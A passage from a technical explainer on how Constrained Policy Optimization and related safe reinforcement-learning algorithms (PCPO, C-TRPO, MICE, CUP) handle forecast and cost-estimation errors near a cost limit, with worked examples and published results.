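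The line search catches some of these errors because it can detect a step that is too long for the linear and quadratic approximations. If the linear forecast is 25 but the recomputed surrogate is 27, which is over the limit, CPO shortens the step. But the surrogate is computed from the old policy's data, so a policy can pass with a surrogate of 25 when its true cost is 28. CPO can detect that error only when it runs the new policy and collects the next batch.

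Yang and colleagues also ran CPO with and without the line search at a $\delta$ of 0.01. Without the line search, the reward varied more, especially for the point robot on the Circle task, but CPO learned to meet the cost limit slightly faster. They concluded that the line search makes CPO more conservative because it usually shortens the step. They expected it to matter less at a smaller $\delta$, where the approximations are already more accurate.

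### When recovery starts

A large enough error leaves the policy so far over the limit that no single update can bring it back. The threshold follows from the approximate problem. With $c$ for the excess cost and $s = b^\top H^{-1} b$, the shortest step that brings the forecast down to the limit is

$$x = -\frac{c}{s}\,H^{-1}b, \qquad \text{for which} \qquad x^\top H x = \frac{c^2}{s}.$$

The trust region allows $x^\top H x$ to be at most $2\delta$. CPO therefore takes a recovery step when

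$$c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c^2}{b^\top H^{-1} b} > 2\delta,$$

or equivalently when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the largest cut in cost that one update can be expected to make.

The appendix to the 2017 paper defines the trust region without the usual factor of ½, so it compares $c^2/s$ with $\delta$ instead of $2\delta$. Code that combined the appendix's test with the main text's trust region would switch to recovery too early, at about 71% of the excess that should trigger it.

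Achiam and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to recovery steps, but Yang and colleagues proved a related one for PCPO when it starts from a policy that breaks the limit. It has the same form as CPO's bound, with $\delta$ replaced by $\delta + c^2/(2s)$. If the excess is twice what one step can remove, this expression equals $5\delta$, and the bound allows an excess $\sqrt5$ (about 2.2) times as large for the same $\varepsilon$. A policy already far over its limit therefore has a weaker guarantee for its next update.

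### How errors become bias or swings

Forecast errors can cause either steady violation of the cost limit or oscillation, as a simple example shows. Suppose the limit is 25 and one update can lower the cost by at most 6. Higher cost also brings more reward, so every ordinary update aims for a forecast of exactly 25. The error is the new policy's true cost minus its forecast cost.

Suppose the actual cost after each update is always 3 higher than predicted. With a limit of 25, the first update is predicted to bring the cost to 25 but brings it to 28. The excess of 3 is small enough for another ordinary update, which has the same result. The cost stays at 28 for as long as the error persists, because CPO measures the violation correctly each time but has no way to correct its predictions. A designer who knew about the error could set the limit to 22 and get a cost of 25.

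Errors of +3, −2 and +9 give a different result:

| Update | Cost before | Kind of update | Forecast | Error | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Ordinary | 25 | +3 | 28 |
| 2 | 28 | Ordinary | 25 | −2 | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | Ordinary | 25 | +9 | 34 |
| 4 | 34 | Recovery | 28 | 0 | 28 |

After the third update, the cost is 9 over the limit, more than one step can remove, so CPO takes a recovery step. The four new policies have an average cost of 28.25, almost the same as in the steady case. The swings therefore come from variation in the errors, while constant errors cause bias.

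Errors larger than the biggest cut a single update can make are worse still, because the cost keeps rising even though every update after the first is meant only to reduce it. With a constant error of +7, the first update brings the cost to 32. The recovery step that follows is forecast to lower it to 26 but raises it to 33, and the next one raises it to 34.

Curvature alone is more likely to cause bias than swings. The term $\tfrac12 x^\top M x$ has the same value for a step $x$ and for the opposite step $-x$, so where the cost curves upwards, the linear forecast is too low whether the update is meant to raise the cost or lower it. The error changes sign only if the policy moves to a region, or in a direction, where the cost curves the other way.

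Swings may therefore require an additional cause, such as random error in the estimated cost. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's oscillations near the limit to this error. Step size would still matter, because the same error in the estimated gradient produces a larger error in cost when the step is longer.

### Experiments that vary the step size

The clearest demonstration that long steps can make costs swing comes from a different algorithm, vanilla policy gradient, which follows the estimated reward gradient without a cost limit or a trust region. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) used it to train a simulated cart to stay near a goal while balancing a pole for 200 time steps. The expected cost fell during training at a learning rate of 0.025, but at 0.25 the cost of individual runs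 oscillated wildly, which the paper describes as catastrophic.

They compared this with a more cautious method of their own, which tests each candidate policy on held-out episodes from the old policy. The test gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would be more likely to produce, and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is too high, the method keeps the old policy. With this method, the expected cost fell steadily even at the learning rate of 0.25. At 0.025, however, vanilla policy gradient reached the best return sooner.

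The cart-pole study applies only indirectly to CPO. A learning rate multiplies the gradient, so a steep gradient produces a long step, whereas CPO rescales every step to fit its trust region. The study shows that long steps can cause large swings, but not that a $\delta$ of 0.01 is too large for CPO.

One comparison did vary a step size for CPO. An appendix to *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (2022) gives results on the Safety Gym task in which the Point robot presses buttons, after 300 epochs with five seeds:

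| Step size | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 83.2 ± 6.8 | 17.2 ± 0.1 |
| 0.00003 | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 19.2 ± 1.9 |
| 0.0001 | 75.2 ± 7.1 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit at all three step sizes, and the smallest had the highest cost. That cost may still have been falling after 300 epochs, or the result could be noise, since there were only five seeds and the differences are modest. The "step size" may also be a learning rate rather than $\delta$. The same appendix reports results for different values of CPO's clip ratio, a PPO setting that the 2017 algorithm doesn't have, so the code probably differed from standard CPO.

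A similar test of another method gives little support for step size as the main cause. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) varied the step size of its algorithm, CUP, and found that performance stayed stable. The cost still fluctuated around its target across the settings.

Perhaps the most informative comparison for CPO is an unplanned one between two experiments on Point-Gather, the task with apples and bombs. Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with a $\delta$ of 0.01, and Yang and colleagues later used 0.0001. Both teams used batches of 50,000 steps, episodes of 15 steps, a cost limit of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.995 and policy networks of the same size. Neither used a failure predictor on this task. Only $\delta$ differs among the main settings that both papers list.

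The smaller $\delta$ brought no obvious benefit. CPO had kept the cost almost exactly at the limit in 2017, but in 2020 its violation was 15 times that of PCPO for the same improvement in reward. Yang and colleagues measured cost accumulated over training, which is higher when an algorithm brings the cost down slowly as well as when it ends above the limit. Slow recovery could explain the result at least as well as poor control near the limit, and undocumented differences in code could also have contributed.

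A proper test would train CPO at several values of $\delta$ with everything else fixed, and report the cost of every policy in each run. None of these studies did that. The theory gives good reason to expect smaller forecast errors at a smaller $\delta$, but nobody has measured how much of CPO's instability this would remove.

### The price of small steps

Small steps make recovery slow. If the robot starts with a mean cost of 61 and each update lowers it by 6, it needs six updates to reach a limit of 25. With a $\delta$ one hundred times smaller, each update lowers the cost by 0.6 and the robot needs 60 updates. At Ray and colleagues' batch size of 30,000 environment steps, 60 updates take 1.8 million steps, nearly a fifth of a 10-million-step training run.

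With thirty episodes per batch, the slower policy also spends about 33,000 steps in hazards beyond what the limit allows before its cost falls to 25, compared with about 3,800 for the faster one. This may not matter when training in a simulator, but on a physical robot the smaller step size could be more dangerous.

Smaller steps also make CPO more likely to ignore reward, because each update can remove less of the excess cost. For example, a policy with a cost of 27 is only 2 over the limit. One update at the larger $\delta$ can pursue reward while returning the policy to the limit, but at the smaller $\delta$ a single update can't remove the excess, so CPO needs three recovery steps before it can pursue reward.

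Learning also slows, and each update becomes harder to judge. When the true change in cost is only 0.6, a batch of thirty episodes may be too small to show whether the cost rose or fell. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) address this by choosing the step size and batch size together, so that performance improves at every update with high probability. Their method accounts for danger within the reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a separate cost limit.

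Long periods of recovery can also leave a policy safe but useless. *SB-TRPO* tested CPO with a cost limit of zero, so any cost was a violation, and CPO ended with negative rewards on five of seven tasks. On one of the other two, in which a car drives around a circle, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery.

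The same paper describes a small problem in which this kind of update can never find the best policy. The agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and another incurs a cost. The best policy enters and then takes the safe action. An untrained agent sometimes takes the costly action, so entering raises its expected cost. CPO therefore never makes the agent more likely to enter than it was at the start, even though the agent could have learned to act safely once inside.

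## How do errors in the estimated cost mislead the update?

Short steps keep CPO's approximations accurate, but the update can still go wrong if its estimates are wrong. CPO needs the current policy's mean cost to calculate the excess $c$, and the cost gradient $b$ to predict how a change of policy will affect that mean cost. It estimates both from one batch of episodes, with help from the cost critic. The batch may be too small, and the critic may be biased. The critic also measures discounted cost, whereas the limit usually applies to an undiscounted count, and all the data come from the policy that CPO is about to replace.

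### Thirty episodes are a small sample

Ray and colleagues' batch of 30,000 steps holds only 30 Safety Gym episodes. Suppose episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, because only some layouts put hazards in the robot's way. The standard error of the batch mean is then $30/\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$, about a fifth of the limit of 25.

CPO updates the policy using the mean cost of a batch, which can differ from the policy's true mean cost. Suppose the limit and the true mean cost are both 25, but the batch mean is 28. The update corrects for an excess of 3 that doesn't exist, and the true cost falls to 22. If the next batch contains easy layouts, its mean is too low, and the update lets the true cost rise too far. Errors in successive batches are independent, so they push the cost to both sides of the limit.

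Noise can also change the kind of update CPO makes. In the earlier example, one update could change the cost by at most 4. If the error follows a bell curve, a policy exactly at the limit will appear to be more than 4 above it about 23% of the time. CPO then takes a recovery step and gives up reward unnecessarily. Equally often, the policy appears to be more than 4 below the limit, and CPO maximises reward as if there were no limit. The line search can't detect either mistake because it uses the same batch.

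Larger batches reduce the standard error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many episodes. Bringing it down to 1 would take 900 episodes per batch, which leaves 11 updates in a 10-million-step training run, compared with 333 at the usual batch size.

The 2017 experiments had much less of this noise on at least one task, Point-Gather, where a batch held more than 3,000 episodes and the limit was 0.1 bombs per episode. If the robot collects at most one bomb per episode, the standard error is about 0.005, or 5% of the limit. This may partly explain why CPO kept the cost so close to the limit there.

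### Why the update favours underestimated costs

Errors that average zero can still produce a consistent bias when an algorithm chooses between noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two estimates is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other, so it averages 4.5. An algorithm that picks the action with the lower estimate will therefore underestimate that action's cost by 0.5 on average.

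CPO's update has the same weakness, as its formula shows. Let the estimated cost gradient be $\hat b = b + e$, where $e$ is the error. The update is then $x = \frac{1}{\kappa}H^{-1}(g - \lambda \hat b)$, and the true change in cost (to first order) differs from the forecast by

$$b^\top x - \hat b^\top x = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\, e^\top H^{-1}(g - \lambda b) + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\, e^\top H^{-1} e.$$

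If the error has zero mean, is unrelated to the reward gradient and hardly affects $\lambda$ and $\kappa$, the term with $g - \lambda b$ averages to zero. The last term does not, because $e^\top H^{-1} e$ is positive whatever the direction of the error. So whenever the limit affects the update, the true cost tends to end up above the forecast, because the update moves the policy towards behaviour whose cost the batch underestimated.

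This bias depends on the variance of the error, so doubling the batch size roughly halves the bias. It would make the policy steadily violate its constraint, as CPO does in Safety Gym, but it is unknown how much of CPO's violation this bias explains.

### Critics that miss rare costs

The cost critic adds errors of its own, especially when costs are rare. Suppose one visit in a hundred to some state leads to a cost of 50, so the expected cost is 0.5. If a batch contains 30 visits, there is a 74% chance that none of them leads to a cost, in which case the state looks safe. In the remaining batches, its average cost is at least 1.7. The estimates are right on average, but a critic fitted to a recent batch will usually underestimate the cost and occasionally overestimate it by a lot.

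Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the cost critic's error during training by comparing its estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several environments, both in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, a penalty method.

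The proposed explanation for the low cost estimates is that algorithms minimise noisy estimates when the cost limit is broken. This applies most directly to Q-learning, where the critic's training target contains the lowest estimate over all actions. CPO's critic is not trained on such a minimum. Rare costs could also explain the low estimates, as could a critic whose estimates lag behind as the robot learns to move faster and hits more hazards. The measured underestimation is therefore more convincing than this explanation for it.

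A low cost estimate does not always harm CPO. CPO measures the current policy's cost from the episodes themselves and uses the critic only for cost advantages, so an error that is the same everywhere cancels out. In the earlier hazard example, the expected further cost was 8 for driving on and 4 for turning away, and the policy drove on a quarter of the time, so the cost advantages were +3 and −1. If the critic underestimates both costs by 3, the advantages are unchanged.

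But if it underestimates only the cost of driving on, at 5 instead of 8, the advantages shrink to +0.75 and −0.25. For a new policy that drives on half the time, the forecast rise in cost in this state would be 0.25, when the true rise is 1. Errors concentrated near hazards, where rare costs occur, are therefore the dangerous ones.

### Adding cost near known dangers

One remedy is to make the cost less rare. Achiam and colleagues did this in 2017 with cost shaping, which adds the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the cost. A robot heading for a hazard therefore incurs some cost before it arrives, even in episodes where it misses. This gives the critic many small signals to learn from instead of a few large ones. Cost shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

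Adding predicted probabilities to the cost leaves some of the budget unused. If the robot spends 20 steps in hazards and the predicted probabilities add up to 5 over the episode, 25 is counted against the budget instead of 20. The predictor also learns from the robot's own experience, so it may miss dangers in places the robot has rarely visited.

Gao and colleagues' method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds cost only near states that have already proved costly. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra "intrinsic" cost,

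$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state, after a random projection has compressed both. An identical state adds 1 to the sum, but one at a distance of 0.1 adds only about 0.09, so the method reacts mainly to close matches.

The critic then learns to predict $c + \beta c^I$ instead of the cost $c$. MICE raises the weight $\beta$ when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in sampled episodes, and lowers it when the estimate is above. It also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update so that the critic can converge to the true cost. With the experiments' $\gamma$ of 0.99, this factor falls below 0.05 after 300 updates, so the protection fades even if the critic's estimate is still too low.

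Gao and colleagues compared CPO with and without MICE on navigation and speed-limit tasks, using a cost limit of 25, a $\delta$ of 0.01, six seeds and 10 million steps. Plain CPO exceeded the cost limit on CarGoal. Adding MICE reduced violations while earning similar or better rewards, and the MICE critic's error was close to zero.

Adding a constant cost of 3, 5 or 15 in place of the intrinsic cost reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This fits the point that a uniform error cancels out, since a constant adds the same cost to dangerous and safe states. Training two cost critics and using the higher estimate, a method adapted from the standard TD3 technique, reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

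MICE takes extra computing time because it compares every sampled state with the memory, and it can store a dangerous state only after the robot has entered it. For autonomous driving, where unsafe experience is very expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data. They also prove a tighter bound on violations than CPO's by subtracting the expected intrinsic cost, but CPO's bound is so loose that subtracting a few units gives little extra assurance.

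### A discounted forecast for an undiscounted limit

CPO's critic predicts a discounted sum of costs over an infinite horizon, which can change far less than the undiscounted count of hazard steps in an episode. If a policy change adds one hazard step in every 100, the count over a 1,000-step episode rises by 10, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost rises by only about 1.

How much this matters depends on the code. Suppose the limit is 25, and a program subtracts it from the plain count but leaves the forecast change in discounted units. A policy with a cost of 23 may then add a discounted cost of 2, which could mean 20 more hazard steps. At a cost of 27, the program would require a cut of 20 hazard steps when 2 would be enough. The trust region limits both errors, but they still make the cost rise too far when it is below the limit and fall too far when it is above.

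Dividing the count by the episode length, so that both quantities are averages per step, fixes most of the difference in scale, but the discounted cost still gives early steps more weight than late ones. If a change removes one hazard step at the start of the episode and adds two at step 500, where each has a weight of only 0.007, the count rises by 1 while the discounted cost falls by nearly 1. The critic also can't account for how much of the episode remains unless the time step is one of its inputs. This matters because a robot at step 990 has far less cost ahead of it than one at step 10.

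Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, tested the way CPO forecasts changes in cost on a simple task. An agent moves along a line for 100 steps, its cost depends only on its position, and the total must stay below 8. The forecasts' errors were larger than the true changes in cost, so predicting no change would have been more accurate.

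Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO) calculates the gradient of the undiscounted sum of costs directly, by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion. It then makes a linear forecast within a trust region. Its forecasts were far more accurate. Much of this advantage seems to come from avoiding sampling noise, and removing the discount was probably not the main reason. In one set of trials on the same task, a gradient estimated from samples had a relative error of about 36, even though it also used the undiscounted sum. The gradient from the simulator had an error of about 0.001.

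CGPO also adjusts its trust region during training. It divides the distance between the new policy's true cost and the limit by the error in the cost forecast, and shrinks the trust region if this ratio is below a chosen threshold. For example, if the limit is 25, the forecast was 21 and the true cost is 24, the ratio is 1/3. CGPO makes a similar check on reward. However, the cost check misses forecast errors when the forecast equals the limit. The distance from the limit and the forecast error are then the same number, so the ratio is 1 however large the error. Since the thresholds are below 1, CGPO never shrinks the region because of cost in this case.

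Dai and colleagues compared the algorithms on four simulated robots with five seeds. The table shows what percentage of updates near the limit broke it. SHAC-Lag is a learned-penalty method that also uses gradients from the simulator.

| Task | CPO | SHAC-Lag | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5.96 | 46.31 | 3.96 |
| Reacher | 30.68 | 50.59 | 14.29 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 65.90 | 7.31 |
| Ant | 24.56 | 57.53 | 6.44 |

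CPO has no figure for HalfCheetah because it never found the best policy within the limit, and so made too few updates near the limit. CGPO broke the limit less often than CPO on the other three tasks, and it needed about a quarter to three fifths as many steps to converge. SHAC-Lag's cost kept oscillating around the limit, which shows that accurate gradients alone do not prevent violations.

CGPO's main drawback is that it needs a simulator whose equations it can differentiate, so Dai and colleagues had to build their own test tasks. Forecasts were less accurate for HalfCheetah, whose dynamics are harder to differentiate. A learned model can supply the gradients instead. This worked on two tasks but took extra computing time, and errors in the learned model would become errors in the forecast.

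### Data from a policy that is about to change

CPO collects new episodes for every update, but they show only what happened under the old policy. Suppose the old policy enters a narrow gap between two hazards in one episode out of thirty. If that episode happens to be free of cost, the gap looks like a safe short cut, and the new policy may use it in half of its episodes on the evidence of a single success. The critic is based on even older data. CPO refits it after each policy update, so the critic used to evaluate a new batch was trained on episodes from the policy before the one that collected that batch.

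Off-policy methods have a more severe version of this problem because they reuse data from many earlier policies. Reusing data means they need much less new experience, which matters when every episode runs on a real robot. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a standard off-policy algorithm with a learned penalty and compared its cost estimates with average costs over 100 new episodes. The algorithm severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the limit.

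Even a uniform error in the estimated cost is harmful, because the algorithm compares the critic's estimate directly with the limit to decide whether to raise or lower the penalty. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 23, the algorithm lowers the penalty when it should raise it.

Wu and colleagues replace the single critic with several that start from different random weights, and estimate the cost as the mean of their predictions plus $k$ times the standard deviation. If four critics predict 4, 5, 6 and 9, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so the cautious estimate is 6.9 for $k = 0.5$ and 9.7 for $k = 2$. The predictions tend to differ most where data are scarce, so unfamiliar actions get higher cost estimates.

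With $k = 0$, the policy broke the cost limit much more often and never learned to satisfy it on two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1. Larger values of $k$ generally lowered the cost, but very large ones also limited the reward. The method can still be too optimistic early in training, as on PointButton2, where costs are sparse and even the cautious estimate initially did not exceed the true cost.

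Caution also tends to persist, because when an algorithm overestimates the cost of a place, the robot stays away and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Underestimates can be corrected because the robot goes there and incurs the actual cost. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a penalty term that keeps the policy in a small region, where the critics' estimates gradually move closer together and the extra caution shrinks.

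The full method was tested on an advertising platform, where the policy could change only once a week. Its task was to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting their targets for return on investment. Over four weeks, the rate of missed targets fell from 30.6% to 17.3%. In the final week, the rates for four other methods ranged from 19.5% to 23.1%. Payments under the full method were also more than twice as high as under the best alternative that week, so caution did not make the policy too conservative in this trial. The trial does not show how much of these results came from the cautious estimates and how much from the penalty term.

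In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train several critics to predict the whole distribution of future cost. They pool the predictions and discard the lowest, which makes the cost estimate more cautious. If the predictions are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, discarding the two zeros raises the mean from 3.3 to 5. They acknowledge that their method can't control the cost of exploration effectively while the critics are still unreliable, as they often are early in training.

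Offline learning uses a fixed set of data, so it can't correct a wrong cost estimate by trying the action. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) therefore trains the critic to give unsafe and unfamiliar actions an average cost above a chosen threshold. The policy then avoids these actions, even unfamiliar ones that would have been safe.

### When each policy invalidates the last estimate

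An estimate without noise or bias can still mislead an algorithm, because changing the policy changes the quantity being estimated. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives a small example in which every probability is exact.

An agent starts in a state where it chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the other direction otherwise. Moving left ends the episode in failure. Moving right leads to a second state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to the start with probability 0.7. Every step reduces the total reward, so choosing left gives a higher expected reward because it tends to end the episode sooner. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.85.

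Suppose the current policy always chooses right. Choosing left once and right from then on leads to failure with probability 0.82, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to always choosing left. But it now chooses left every time it returns to the start, which raises its probability of failure to 0.89, above the limit. The agent switches back to right, left again appears to have a failure probability of 0.82, and the cycle repeats forever.

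The cycle arises partly because Lee and colleagues require a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, whereas CPO's policies can choose at random. Choosing left about 82% of the time would give a failure probability of exactly 0.85. CPO's surrogate also counts the changed choice at each of the old policy's visits to the start, about two per episode when that policy always chooses right. It would predict a failure probability of 1.05 for always choosing left, which is impossible but errs on the side of caution. The example therefore shows how feedback can cause oscillation, but not that CPO would oscillate in the same way.

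The proposed remedy, recursive constraints, requires an action to satisfy the current constraint and every earlier version of it. Once left has shown a risk of 0.89, the agent rules it out permanently and settles on right. But applying this rule directly during learning could permanently exclude a good action because of one bad early estimate. The practical algorithm therefore checks the risk of failure within one step, then two, and so on up to a fixed horizon, and allows an action only if it passes every check. The one-step risk doesn't depend on the policy, so the checks have a stable starting point.

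Lee and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff, where the agent's moves went in a random direction half the time. For limits around 0.8, the ordinary method kept switching between policies and classed unsafe ones as safe. The recursive version settled and stayed within the limit. However, it tends to overestimate risk, so it can reject safe actions. It also needs a model of how actions lead to new states, and Lee and colleagues have not extended it to neural networks. They warn that with neural networks, this kind of switching between policies could easily be mistaken for ordinary randomness in training.

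## Can changing CPO's update stop the swings?

Better cost estimates reduce the number of errors that affect CPO's updates. A designer can also accept that the estimates are noisy and change how CPO updates the policy near the cost limit, so that each error does less damage.

### A stricter limit

The simplest change is to keep the algorithm as it is and set a lower limit than the designer wants. This works well against a constant bias, but it sacrifices a lot of reward when costs swing, because the whole swing has to fit under the real limit. If successive policies alternate between costs of 15 and 35, the designer has to lower the limit from 25 to about 15. Half of the policies then have a cost of only 5 and miss the reward they could have earned with a cost closer to 25.

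He, Zhao and Liu (2023) took the idea to its extreme in *AutoCost*, aiming for no violations by robots in Safety Gym. With a limit of 0.5, CPO's average cost fell to 0.5, but with a limit of zero it never reached zero. Since cost can't be negative, any fluctuation around a limit of zero is a violation. They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but lost a lot of reward.

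CPO's recovery step explains both results. Even a policy with zero cost exceeds a limit of −1.0 by 1, and the lower the policy's cost, the less an update can reduce it. No allowed update reaches the limit, so CPO keeps taking recovery steps, which reduce cost without regard to reward. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, behaved much the same with negative limits as with a limit of zero.

Less extreme limits involve the same trade-off between safety and reward. *SB-TRPO* reports CPO's results at cost limits of 15 and 0 on four tasks. On Car Circle, lowering the limit to 0 raised the share of episodes without any cost from 54% to 99%, but the average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero, fell from 8.3 to 0.96. On Point Goal, the share rose from 69% to 86%, and the reward fell from 0.29 to −1.3.

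He and colleagues concluded that the cost signal needed changing more than the limit did. They first added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard. With this cost, CPO quickly learned a policy without violations, but the change again lowered its reward. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for an extra cost, computed by a neural network with 41 parameters. The algorithm trains agents with 50 candidate networks, keeps the best tenth and makes altered copies of them. Agents trained with the resulting cost had no violations in any of the test environments and earned about as much reward as agents without it. The drawback is that each candidate requires a full training run with both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

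### Projecting back onto the limit

PCPO, the variant that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, splits each update into two parts. It first takes the step that raises reward fastest within the trust region, as if there were no limit. It then moves to the nearest policy whose forecast cost meets the limit. With $g$ and $b$ for the reward and cost gradients and $c$ for the excess cost, as before, the full change in parameters is

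$$x = \eta H^{-1}g - \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\eta\, b^\top H^{-1} g + c}{b^\top L^{-1} b}\Big) L^{-1} b, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}.$$

The first term is the reward step and the second is the projection. The matrix $L$ determines what "nearest" means. PCPO measures distance by how much the policy's behaviour changes if $L = H$, and by how much its parameters change if $L$ is the identity matrix.

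In the earlier example, where the cost was 31 and one trust-region step could change the forecast by at most 4, CPO took a recovery step to 27. PCPO's reward step might raise the forecast to 33, after which the projection (with $L = H$) lowers it to the limit of 25. The projection has no trust region of its own, so the complete move has a divergence of about $3\delta$. PCPO includes a reward step in every update, but it relies on the forecast at distances where the forecast is least accurate.

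When a policy already meets the limit, PCPO can take a shorter step than CPO. Suppose the cost is exactly at the limit of 25, and the reward step would raise the forecast cost by 3.6, when the most the trust region allows is 4. PCPO's projection cancels that rise, which leaves a step only 44% as long as the trust region allows. CPO would use the full length to move along the limit. PCPO's steps are therefore shortest where reward and cost conflict most, which should reduce forecast errors but also slow learning.

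Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO violated constraints 3.5 times less than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward, averaged over four tasks. A later comparison by Milosevic and colleagues did not reproduce the gain in reward. They trained ten algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. They measured violations by cost regret, which adds up each policy's excess over the limit during training. Ten policies with a cost of 35 add 100 to the regret, and policies under the limit add nothing. PCPO had lower regret than CPO on five of the eight tasks but earned less reward on seven. With the ant, its regret was 251 against CPO's 1,324, and its reward was 1,710 against 3,107.

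The related methods FOCOPS and CUP avoid working with the inverse of $H$. FOCOPS first solves almost the same problem as CPO over all possible policies, including ones the network cannot represent, and then fits the network to the solution by ordinary gradient steps. CUP improves the policy and then projects it back onto the limit, as PCPO does, but like FOCOPS it uses only first derivatives.

Neither CUP nor FOCOPS steadied the cost in the comparison by Milosevic and colleagues. CUP had higher regret than CPO on all eight tasks, and FOCOPS did on seven. Both adjust a penalty weight as they learn, much as a Lagrangian method does, so they may share its tendency to overshoot. They can also be slower than CPO. In timings on Point Goal, *SB-TRPO* reports that an update took about eight times as long with FOCOPS as with CPO, and thirteen times as long with CUP, because they made many passes over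 each batch.

### A trust region that shrinks near the limit

CPO's trust region is the same size however close the policy is to the cost limit, so a policy with a cost of 24 may change as much in one update as a policy with a cost of 5. The limit has no effect on the update until a step would cross it. Milosevic and colleagues attribute CPO's oscillation to this late reaction combined with noisy cost estimates. Their alternative, C-TRPO (constrained trust region policy optimisation), makes the limit part of the trust region.

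It does this by adding a barrier term to the divergence:

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \beta B \le \delta, \qquad B = F - (m-F)\ln\frac{m}{m-F}.$$

Here $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's margin, or unused budget, and $F$ is the forecast change in cost. The weight $\beta$ sets the barrier's strength. When $F = 1$, $B \approx 0.05$ at a margin of 10 and $B \approx 0.31$ at a margin of 2, so the same change in cost uses up about six times as much of the trust region's allowance. Any policy whose forecast cost is above the limit has an infinite $B$ and lies outside the trust region.

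C-TRPO solves an approximate version, as CPO does. For small changes $B$ is about $F^2/(2m)$, and the largest change in cost that an update can be expected to make becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta s}{1 + \beta s/m}}, \qquad s = b^\top H^{-1} b.$$

Without the barrier it would be $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, as in CPO. Suppose that is 4 hazard steps, and that $\beta s$ equals 40:

| Mean cost (limit 25) | Margin | Largest forecast rise, CPO | Largest forecast rise, C-TRPO |
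|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

CPO takes full-sized steps towards the cost limit and shortens only the last one before reaching it, whereas C-TRPO shortens its steps gradually as it approaches. C-TRPO's barrier restricts only policy changes that alter the cost, so updates that raise reward at constant cost can still be large.

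As $\beta$ goes to 0, the barrier matters only at the cost limit itself, and C-TRPO's set of allowed policies becomes the same as CPO's. Milosevic and colleagues prove that with exact costs and infinitely small steps, a policy that starts within the cost limit never crosses it and still converges to the best policy the limit allows. A fixed penalty for being close to the limit would prevent that convergence when the best policy lies on the limit, because it would keep pushing the final policy away.

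The right value of $\beta$ depends on how the code measures cost. If it counts hazard steps per episode instead of averaging them per step, $s/m$ is 1,000 times larger for 1,000-step episodes, and so is the barrier's effect at the same $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 1, which Milosevic and colleagues recommend, could therefore be far too strong or too weak in code that uses other units.

Estimation errors can still push a policy over the limit, where the barrier is undefined. After any measured violation, C-TRPO ignores reward and lowers cost within an ordinary trust region, whereas CPO takes a recovery step only if one update can't remove the excess. C-TRPO resumes pursuing reward only once the cost has fallen to 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25. This is hysteresis, as in a thermostat that switches heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Without it, C-TRPO could resume pursuing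 reward with the cost just below 25, where the barrier leaves the policy almost no room to move, and the policy could get stuck.

### What the barrier and the hysteresis achieved

Milosevic and colleagues used four speed-limit tasks (the first four rows) and four involving unsafe areas:

| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Regret, CPO | Regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
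| HalfCheetah | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
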